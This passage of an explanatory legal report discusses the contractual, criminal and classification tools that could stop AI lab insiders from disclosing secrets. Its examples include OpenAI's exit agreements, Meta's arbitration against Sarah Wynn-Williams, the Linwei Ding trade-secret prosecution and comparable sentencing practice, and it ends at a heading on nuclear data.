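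A non-compete clause restricts a departing employee from joining or starting a rival business, but it doesn't stop them from publishing. California treats nearly all such clauses as void, and its supreme court refused to make an exception for a narrow one in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Many other states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope, as do English courts. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. AI advances quickly enough that a competitor may find the same method independently in that time.

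A liquidated damages clause sets in advance the amount owed for a breach, often as a sum for each breach. Under *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), California courts treat the sum as an unenforceable penalty unless it bears a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected when they signed. English courts are more permissive. Under *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest can go beyond compensation. A laboratory could argue that preventing the spread of a dangerous method is such an interest.

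Forfeiture of equity is potentially the largest penalty. Equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company, usually vests over several years, so the employee earns the right to keep it in stages. Someone who leaves early loses the unvested part, and courts generally accept this. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court allowed it for a stockbroker who had resigned before his shares vested. Taking vested equity is more doubtful in California, because the court treated restricted shares as a form of wages, and the state forbids employers to withhold earned wages until someone signs away legal claims. The law in Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated, is more favorable to employers. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a clause under which former partners lost deferred payments if they competed with the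 firm.

Under most of these clauses, the company has to bring a case before it gets anything, but a forfeiture clause lets it withhold the shares and leaves the former employee to bring the case.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used this advantage against people who were leaving. Its termination letters required them to sign a release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days or lose their vested equity units. The exit agreement also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story in May 2024. She had seen the agreement and reported that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In two cases she reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to sign.

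OpenAI could also pressure people who hesitated to sign by threatening to exclude them from equity sales. It was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and depended on "tender offers", occasional sales that the company arranged. When one departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company warned that those who did not sign would be unable to take part in future sales, according to documents that Vox reviewed. That employee could have kept the equity with no way to turn it into money.

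Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he has said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to tell outsiders about the agreement's terms.

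OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The second claim was hard to reconcile with 2023 company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The company then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released most people who had already agreed to it.

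The retreat covered only criticism, so Kokotajlo remained bound by the ordinary confidentiality agreement from his time as an employee and could not lawfully have published OpenAI's training methods. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns.

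In July 2024 news emerged that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing and required them to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that imposing a silencing agreement can break the rule even if it silences nobody. They mention one case that led to an $18 million penalty. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

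No court decided whether OpenAI could have carried out its threat. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was partly offering people what they already owned, so a former employee with a good lawyer might well have won. But few people given a week to decide would risk most of their savings on a novel legal argument. It is unclear how many kept quiet as a result, because those who signed could not say so.

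### Meta and Careless People

Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. The company fired her in August 2017, and two weeks later she signed a severance agreement in which she promised to make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products, and to take disputes to arbitration. Eslinger's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (2026) reports that Meta says she accepted $780,000. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that she signed under duress because she needed the health insurance and Meta owed her more than $300,000 in expenses.

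Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. In it, she alleged that executives had harassed her and that Facebook had been willing to help China with censorship. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but chose to enforce the contract instead of suing for defamation, where truth would have been a complete defence. It applied to an emergency arbitrator on 7 March, and he ruled on 12 March. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to an email address she no longer used.

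The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win and would suffer irreparable loss without an order, according to The Washington Times (2025). He barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book and from criticising Meta, even if she believed what she said was true, and ordered her to stop the book's distribution as far as she could. In effect, a private arbitrator gave Meta, within five days, a restraint on speech that a US judge would have been slow to grant.

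The order failed to keep Wynn-Williams's account from readers. Meta had also asked the arbitrator to stop publication, but he found he had no power over the publisher, Macmillan, or its imprint Flatiron Books, because neither had signed the severance agreement. Macmillan said the order had "no impact" on it (Fortune, 2025), and Flatiron told Engadget it would continue to promote the book. *Careless People* became a number one *New York Times* bestseller. Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, attributes the public discussion partly to Meta's attempt to silence her. Nobody can say how many copies the book would have sold without the dispute.

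It was much more effective against Wynn-Williams herself. Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, in addition to other damages. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost her $800,000, which is more than Meta says it paid her. A critical memoir could contain far more than 16 if the arbitrator counted each remark as a breach. In March 2026 Meta also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order at her public appearances. Her complaint describes hundreds of invitations she turned down. In April a second arbitrator, who had taken over the case, warned that she would probably violate the order if she appeared at an event where she should know her book was for sale. The next month, she sat through an entire panel discussion at the Hay Festival without speaking.

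Meta told Fortune (2026) that she was using the legal process to sell books. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to lift the order, ruling that she had waited too long. She had by then taken part in the arbitration for more than a year, according to *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026). The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, so Meta has not yet been awarded any of the money it claims.

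Her defence also shows how uncertain the protections are. Legal experts told KQED in 2025 that federal and Californian labour laws protected the book and its author, and Wynn-Williams cites a 2024 labour board decision against a milder clause in another Meta agreement. But the Silenced No More Act came into force after she signed. Federal labour law also excludes supervisors, which is probably why she stresses in her complaint that she could not hire people or approve budgets on her own.

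### How much NDAs silence people

Individual cases are weak evidence of how many employees a contract silences, because most of those employees never come to anyone's attention. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) provides the best evidence, using reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. Beginning in 2019, California, Illinois and New Jersey barred employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. If fear of NDAs had been keeping workers from criticizing their employers, reviews in those states should have become more negative than reviews elsewhere.

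In the 2022 version of the study, Sockin and colleagues found that the laws reduced firms' average ratings by about 5 per cent, enough to take a firm from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. Workers also put more negative information into their reviews and made more complaints to federal agencies. People who wrote negative reviews became less likely to hide details of who they were, which fits the idea that they had feared retaliation.

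A drop of about a fifth of a star is modest, but it is an average over all reviewers, most of whom probably had no unlawful conduct to report. The effect on those who did may have been much larger.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found a similar pattern in the press. After states weakened NDAs about misconduct, newspapers and other business media published more about the affected companies, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. Firms may have behaved better as a result. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states restricted NDAs.

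The main weakness of the Glassdoor study is that the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the NDA provisions. Publicity about the laws may also have encouraged people to speak. With only three states, some other change in one of them, such as a wave of local scandals, could have affected the result.

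Posting a Glassdoor review is also very different from leaking a training method. The laws concerned unlawful conduct and left companies free to protect their technical secrets. Reviewers could post anonymously in a few minutes, and most had little equity at stake. The study is therefore good evidence that NDAs suppress complaints about employers, but weak evidence that they keep dangerous research secret. A law that narrows NDAs for misconduct might greatly increase such complaints without much affecting whether dangerous research stays secret.

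An NDA can silence people even when no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US federal auditor, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage employees from making reports because they don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues argue that companies keep writing such terms because the terms work. An employee with a lawyer is less likely to be fooled, but Kokotajlo's case shows that a lawyer can remove only some of the uncertainty.

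### Where contracts run out

Contract penalties, like damages for misappropriation, do much less to deter someone who cannot pay. An engineer with $300,000 in savings would lose all of it after six breaches at Meta's rate of $50,000 each.

A rich employee may consider the same sum affordable. The $7 million that Xuechen Li allegedly received for his xAI shares is 140 times that amount. The company could write a larger sum into the contract, but a court can more easily call a larger sum a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

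Like Macmillan, someone who receives a secret has usually signed no confidentiality agreement. But the company can sometimes sue an outsider for knowingly persuading someone to break a contract, which lawyers call tortious interference. In 1995 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, who had signed such an agreement. CBS's lawyers feared a claim of tortious interference, partly because the network had promised to cover Wigand's costs in a libel suit, so CBS held back the full interview for a few months. It broadcast the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony from a court case.

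Outsiders can also weaken a contract by paying the cost of breaking it. One proposal after the OpenAI affair was for donors to cover the legal fees, damages and lost income of people who break their NDAs in the public interest. Breach of contract rarely leads to prison, so money could remove much of the risk, and a wealthy donor could have replaced Kokotajlo's $2 million, for example.

A donor who promises the money in advance risks a claim for tortious interference, and the promise may be unenforceable. In California, an agreement to cover someone's liability for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when they do it. A court might not treat every breach of contract as unlawful, but it would probably treat misappropriating a trade secret that way. An agreement to cover an act already done is usually valid unless the act was a felony. Donors are therefore safer if they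 wait until after the disclosure, but insiders need the reassurance while they are deciding whether to speak.

Donors also have to judge what the information is worth before they have seen it. The insider could show it to a few trusted experts who would vouch for it, but doing so may already break the NDA. If funding became common, some insiders might hold out for it when they would otherwise have come forward without payment. A competitor or a foreign state can make the same offer, with more money and fewer scruples. A fund that pays for any disclosure would be a mistake, since donors can be wrong about which research is safe to release.

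### Equity as the strongest penalty

The best argument for relying on contracts is that employees can lose more in equity than in any fine they are likely to face. Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in equity was about eight times $250,000, the usual maximum fine for an individual convicted of stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, though a judge can go higher if the gain or loss was large. Wynn-Williams lost 13,167 unvested share units when Meta fired her, and she puts their present value at about $8 million in her complaint. Equity also gives staff a reason to protect the company's secrets without any threat, because a damaging leak would make their shares worth less.

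A company can withhold equity quickly, without having to try to recover assets that the employee has hidden or spent. Tender offers also give it leverage over people whose shares have already vested. Sayidali and colleagues warn that the main AI whistleblower bills before Congress in 2026 don't clearly forbid companies from taking back equity in retaliation, so companies could still apply this pressure even if the bills pass.

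But the pressure weakens once an employee has sold shares, as Li allegedly did before copying xAI's files. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a company can seriously harm itself by publicly threatening its own staff, particularly if it wants to keep hiring researchers who have other offers.

The company also has to know who broke the agreement. Public critics identify themselves, as Kokotajlo and Wynn-Williams did, but an engineer who secretly sells a training method to a competitor keeps both the shares and the payment unless caught. Companies can therefore impose equity penalties most reliably on open critics, though open criticism is usually much less dangerous than selling a method secretly.

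## Prison and fines for stealing trade secrets

The threat of prison can frighten insiders who have no savings to lose in a lawsuit, as well as those rich enough to treat damages as a business expense. In the United States, federal prosecutors can seek prison sentences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (EEA), which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. The maximum sentences are long, but people who took technology from Silicon Valley companies have often received a small fraction of them. It is also doubtful whether the EEA covers an insider who publishes a secret without wanting anyone to make money from it.

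### What prosecutors have to prove

The EEA creates two offences, economic espionage (section 1831) and theft of trade secrets (section 1832). For both, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent, received or possessed a trade secret without permission. They can also charge attempts and conspiracies, so they can act before the secret reaches anyone. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the information turns out not to be one.

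The main differences, which come from the text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, concern who is supposed to benefit and how.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Prosecutors need not prove it | The defendant must intend it or know it will follow |
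| Link to commerce | None | The secret must relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Usual maximum fine for an individual, per count | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more |

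Prosecutors can often bring other charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists computer crime, wire fraud and transporting stolen property. It adds that the Economic Espionage Act applies abroad if the offender is a US national or committed part of the crime in the United States. The Act therefore still covers an American engineer who publishes trade secrets from another country, though US authorities would have to get the engineer back to the United States.

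### A leaker who wants no money

Suppose an engineer publishes a training method on principle and earns nothing from it. Section 1832 requires an intent to convert the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner". The engineer's lawyer would argue that the engineer meant to benefit the public, and that this is not an economic benefit. The Justice Department's manual on intellectual property crime supports part of this argument. It says prosecutors cannot use section 1832 against someone who does not intend anybody to gain economically, though the manual doesn't bind the courts.

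Prosecutors would reply that "anyone" includes strangers, so the engineer doesn't have to profit personally. A published training method saves competitors the cost of discovering it, and someone who publishes to break a company's monopoly arguably wants competitors to have that advantage.

At least one person who apparently sought no money has been convicted. In 2003 Igor Serebryany, a 19-year-old student, pleaded guilty under the EEA to sending secret designs for DirecTV's access cards to websites whose users wanted free satellite television. He had come across the designs while helping to copy documents for the company's lawyers. These users stood to gain economically by avoiding subscription fees, but because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether this was enough for a conviction. He received probation.

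The hardest case is an engineer who knows that competitors will profit but does not care whether they do. Section 1832 uses only "intent" for the economic benefit, but "intending or knowing" for the injury to the owner, and section 1831 uses "intending or knowing" for the benefit to a foreign government. This suggests that merely foreseeing the economic benefit isn't enough. Under the rule of lenity, courts also resolve serious ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But courts have often treated people as intending results that they knew were practically certain, and a jury may infer purpose from an obvious consequence.

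No court appears to have settled the question for someone who discloses secrets purely on principle. The defence would probably be strong for someone who gave a journalist evidence of failed safety tests, because hardly anyone makes money from such evidence. It would be weaker for someone who published a training method, and perhaps weakest for someone who posted model weights that any company could use commercially.

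An engineer who sent a worrying test report to a British regulator, hoping to protect the public, might be open to the more serious charge under Section 1831, because the benefit to the foreign government need not be economic. Prosecutors would have to convince a jury that helping a regulator do its job benefits the British government, and they would probably hesitate to bring such a case involving an ally.

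State law may also cover disclosures that section 1832 does not. California's criminal statute applies to a person who intends to appropriate a trade secret "to the use of another", and it doesn't require that the use be economic. So an engineer in San Francisco whose disclosure falls outside the federal wording might still be prosecuted under state law.

### How a programmer went free

Sergey Aleynikov's case shows how much a few words in a law can matter. He was a programmer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, working on software for high-speed share trading. On his last day there, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code to a server in Germany. He was leaving for a start-up that planned to trade the same way. A jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

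The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out Aleynikov's convictions in 2012, after he had spent about a year in prison. At the time, section 1832 covered a secret related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce (U.S. Code, 2011). Goldman used the software to make money but had no plans to sell or license it, so the court held that the software was neither produced for commerce nor placed in it. The court also held that code sent over the internet was not a stolen "good" under an older law on stolen property, because Aleynikov had taken nothing physical. That holding could also help someone who uploads model weights.

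One of the judges, Guido Calabresi, wrote that he doubted Congress had meant to leave such conduct out, and hoped it would return to the issue. Congress did so within the year, extending section 1832 in December 2012 to cover secrets related to "a product or service used in or intended for use in" commerce. The change came too late to apply to Aleynikov, but New York prosecuted him under state law, and its highest court upheld a conviction in 2018.

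The amendment matters for AI companies because they sell access to their models but rarely sell the software that trains them. Under the old wording, an engineer who took such software could have used Aleynikov's defence. The new wording probably covers it, because the software relates to a service that customers use across state lines. It may still not cover a dangerous discovery unconnected to any product, such as a method of breaking encryption that a company found during research and never intends to use.

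### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he pasted text and diagrams from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying the material as Google's. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and built their case on 105 of them. Those 105 described the chips, network cards and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI models.

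While still at Google, Ding took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He also had an intern swipe his badge at Google so that he would seem to be at the office when he was in China. After he presented at a Chinese technology conference, Google learned of his company in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload.

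A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to 14 counts by charging him with both theft and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets.

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich argued that Google and the prosecutors were turning the company's employee rules into criminal laws. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury, and said that this was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She said that Google had disclosed much of the technology in patents, that one file marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, and that the documents had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on equipment. Breaking a company's rules about documents is not in itself theft of a trade secret, and a company can't make something a trade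 secret just by labeling it confidential. But the trick with the badge made it hard to portray Ding as merely careless, and the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

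On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts. Prosecutors had to show what Ding intended or knew when he took the secrets. Their best evidence came from late 2023, when he applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting talent and promised to help the country build computing power, but he had already finished uploading the files by then. They didn't have to show that China's government had commissioned the theft. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that section 1831 requires no such sponsorship, according to Courthouse News, and the federal appeals court in New York had taken the same view in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng* (2024).

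Prosecutors tried to close this gap by pointing out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. At a hearing in May, the judge doubted that moving stolen files to another device was a new theft. He also thought it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his actions in November.

The judge wrote that even the later evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A plan to sell something to a government one day is weak evidence of an intent to benefit it a year earlier, although a government that buys a useful supercomputer presumably does benefit from it. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also suggests that a defendant's ineptitude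 can undermine the proof that he meant to help a foreign state. An insider who steals a secret and only later looks for a buyer may therefore be guilty of theft but not of espionage.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It can do so because an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

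### How money becomes months

On 1 September 2026 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, as well as a fine. Mint, relying on KQED, reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Even the larger figure is only a tenth of the usual maximum fine for one count.

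Ding's sentence was one day short of a year, which may matter more to him than the fine. Under US immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of at least a year counts as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding was a lawful permanent resident, and his lawyers had warned that he might have to leave the country. This may explain the length of the sentence, although he could still be deported on other grounds.

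The seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years, but the range recommended for Ding was zero to six months. Judges must calculate this range under the federal sentencing guidelines but need not follow it. For theft of trade secrets, the calculation starts at level 6. The judge adds levels according to the financial loss, then adjusts for other facts. For example, a judge adds two levels if the thief knew the secret would go abroad and usually subtracts two or three for a guilty plea. The judge then looks up the final level in a table of prison terms.

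The table below shows the effect of loss alone on a first offender, under the guidelines that applied when Ding received his sentence.

| Loss | Levels added | Total level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0–6 months |
| $200,000 | 10 | 16 | 21–27 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 20 | 33–41 months |
| $10 million | 20 | 26 | 63–78 months |
| $100 million | 24 | 30 | 97–121 months |

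The number of counts makes little difference, because judges normally group such thefts together and add up the losses. The statutory maximum matters only if the recommended term would exceed it.

A range of zero to six months corresponds to offense level 8 or below, so Judge Chhabria must have added little or nothing for loss. If he had treated the $189,000 in restitution as loss, that alone would have added ten levels. He may have left it out because the guidelines exclude money that a victim spends mainly to help the prosecution. Other things being equal, the sentence prosecutors wanted would correspond to a loss of around $10 million.

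The sentencing guidelines use the loss that the thief caused or meant to cause, which can be much less than the value of what he took. A judge may estimate that loss from the cost of developing the secret, or from the amount by which the theft reduced its value. Google spent more than a decade developing the technology, but it still had it after the theft, and Zhisuan is now defunct. The defence also argued that nobody had shown the material had gone to market, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted Ding anyway, but the argument may well have helped him at sentencing.

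Judge Chhabria thought the recommended range was too lenient and imposed a sentence nearly twice its upper end. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

Basing sentences on financial loss makes much less sense for dangerous knowledge. If a dangerous secret has little commercial value, the loss from its theft adds few or no offense levels. The guidelines set a minimum offense level of 14, which means 15 to 21 months for a first offender, if the crime involved a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury. Prosecutors would have to show that the thief was aware of that risk. A judge can also go above the range, as Judge Chhabria did, but the guidelines have no scale for converting the danger of a leak into months, as they do for financial loss.

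### Other sentences

| Defendant | Source of the secrets | Counts of conviction | Maximum prison term | Term imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | 7 | 70 years | 12 months less one day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google | 1 | 10 years | 18 months |
| Peter Kim | Broadcom | 3 | 30 years | 8 months |
| Chenguang Gong | A California maker of military sensors | 1 | 10 years | 46 months |

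Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car programme, downloaded thousands of files in 2016 as he prepared to leave, and later worked for Uber. He faced 33 counts and pleaded guilty to one, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He admitted that the loss was up to $1.5 million. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a loss of that size normally gives an offence level of 20, reduced to 17 for a guilty plea, which corresponds to 24 to 30 months in prison. Judge William Alsup called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, but sentenced Levandowski to 18 months and let him delay serving them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

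Peter Kim copied more than 500 files in the days before he left the chip company Broadcom. The Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* reports that he admitted repeatedly consulting Broadcom's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up. Kim apparently made more use of what he took than Ding did, but his eight-month sentence was shorter. One reason may be that he pleaded guilty, whereas Ding went to trial.

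Courts have been tougher when the loss was large or the secrets had military uses. Gong, who took technology for detecting missile launches, admitted an intended loss of more than $3.5 million. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports that he must pay a $100,000 fine as well as serve nearly four years. In 2022 a judge sentenced Xiaorong You, a chemist, to 14 years for economic espionage and other crimes. She had stolen formulas for coating drinks cans that had cost their owners about $120 million to develop. Her sentence was 14 times as long as the one for stealing secrets about AI supercomputers, largely because of the judge's estimate of the loss. An appeals court upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the judge had miscalculated the loss.

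The case of Peter Williams is a closer comparison for dangerous AI research. Williams ran a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies, and he sold some of these tools to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and received more than seven years in prison. The secrets were valuable as well as dangerous, and the loss, which prosecutors put at $35 million, supported a long sentence under the sentencing guidelines.

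### Sanctions on the recipients

US prosecutors can rarely bring a foreign buyer to court, but the government can cut the buyer off from American money. U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) authorises sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the Act in February 2026, against the Russian broker, its owner and an affiliated company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

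On 19 October the State Department used the same law against Zhisuan and against both the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and complained that it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry also objected, saying the country's progress in AI owed nothing to stolen secrets.

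Such measures can freeze assets in the United States and restrict dealings with banks. They would have little effect on Zhisuan, which no longer operates, but could seriously hurt an investor like MiraclePlus that backs many other companies. So they might make foreign investors more careful about founders who boast of knowing an American company's secrets. But the government can impose them without proving its case to a jury, so the risk of punishing the wrong people is greater than in a criminal trial.

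### Taiwan's longer sentences

Taiwan treats the theft of certain technologies as a threat to national security, even if the thief has no connection to a hostile state. Its National Security Act, amended in 2022, protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies", a government list that includes advanced chipmaking. Stealing one for a foreign power carries 5 to 12 years in prison, and stealing one for use abroad carries 3 to 10. Judges in Taiwan normally start from these minimums, while an American judge who finds no loss may start from no prison time.

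In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the alleged theft of secrets about the most advanced production process of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips. They alleged that Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the local branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines, and had persuaded two former colleagues to give him technical details to help his new employer sell more machines to TSMC. Prosecutors sought 14 years in prison for Chen and nine and seven years for his colleagues. A court reportedly sentenced Chen to ten years in April 2026, about ten times Ding's sentence, although Ding, unlike Chen, had planned to build a competing product.

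Taiwanese courts sometimes reduce prison sentences on appeal. In 2020 a court sentenced three engineers to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison in a case over the American chipmaker Micron's trade secrets, but a higher court sharply reduced the punishments in 2022.

An official list lets courts base the punishment on how important the stolen technology is to the country instead of how much money the owner lost. That would suit dangerous AI research better than the American guidelines do. But officials can list only what they know about, and an algorithmic insight may leak before anyone in government has heard of it.

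## Classification and export controls on dangerous knowledge

The United States also has laws that punish people for disclosing knowledge because it is dangerous, whatever its commercial value. Congress wrote them mainly for military plans, atomic bombs and weapons technology, and most don't cover research that an AI company does on its own initiative. Export controls come closest to covering it, but they exempt published information.

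| Law | What it covers | Maximum prison term | Does it cover a private AI company's research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Information about the national defence | 10 years | Probably only if the government keeps the information secret |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | The same information, passed to a foreign government | Life, or the death penalty in some cases | As above |
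| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material | Life | Only if the research produces such data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | 2 years | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| Export Control Reform Act | Technology that goes abroad or to a foreign national without a required licence | 20 years | Yes, but most of it needs no licence for most countries |

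The maximum criminal fine for an export offence is $1 million. For the other offences, an individual can normally be fined up to $250,000, because a general federal law overrides the smaller sums in the older statutes.

### Government secrets

US prosecutors usually use the Espionage Act of 1917 against people who leak government secrets. For gathering defence information, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* requires an "intent or reason to believe" that the information will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 794 covers people who pass such information to a foreign government and allows any sentence up to life in prison or death, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database.

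A method for automated hacking might well count as information about the national defence, which the Supreme Court defined broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). But courts have also asked whether the government was keeping the information secret. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent reports on the American aircraft industry to Germany. He had compiled them from magazines, correspondence with manufacturers and other open sources, and the armed forces had not tried to keep the material secret. Unlike Heine's sources, an AI company guards its training methods, but that does not mean the government is keeping them secret.

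Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so they can't classify an AI company's own research. An engineer at the company could go to prison under the Espionage Act for leaking classified work it does for the Pentagon, but probably not for leaking a more dangerous method from its own research.

The code-breaking discoveries that AI companies reported to the NSA are a harder case. Under Section 798 of the same part of the US Code, disclosing classified information about codes carries up to ten years in prison. The NSA could classify its own analysis of a discovery, but it is much less clear that receiving a company's report gives the agency control over the company's original work.

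Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has a law that comes closer to covering private research. The National Security Act 2023 covers information that is restricted, or would reasonably be restricted, to protect the country's safety or interests, even if the government does not own it. The maximum sentence is life in prison. However, the offence applies only if the person disclosing the information has reason to know that their purpose is harmful to Britain, and either acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Someone who publishes a method on principle would probably not meet those conditions.

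### Nuclear data and the *Progressive* case

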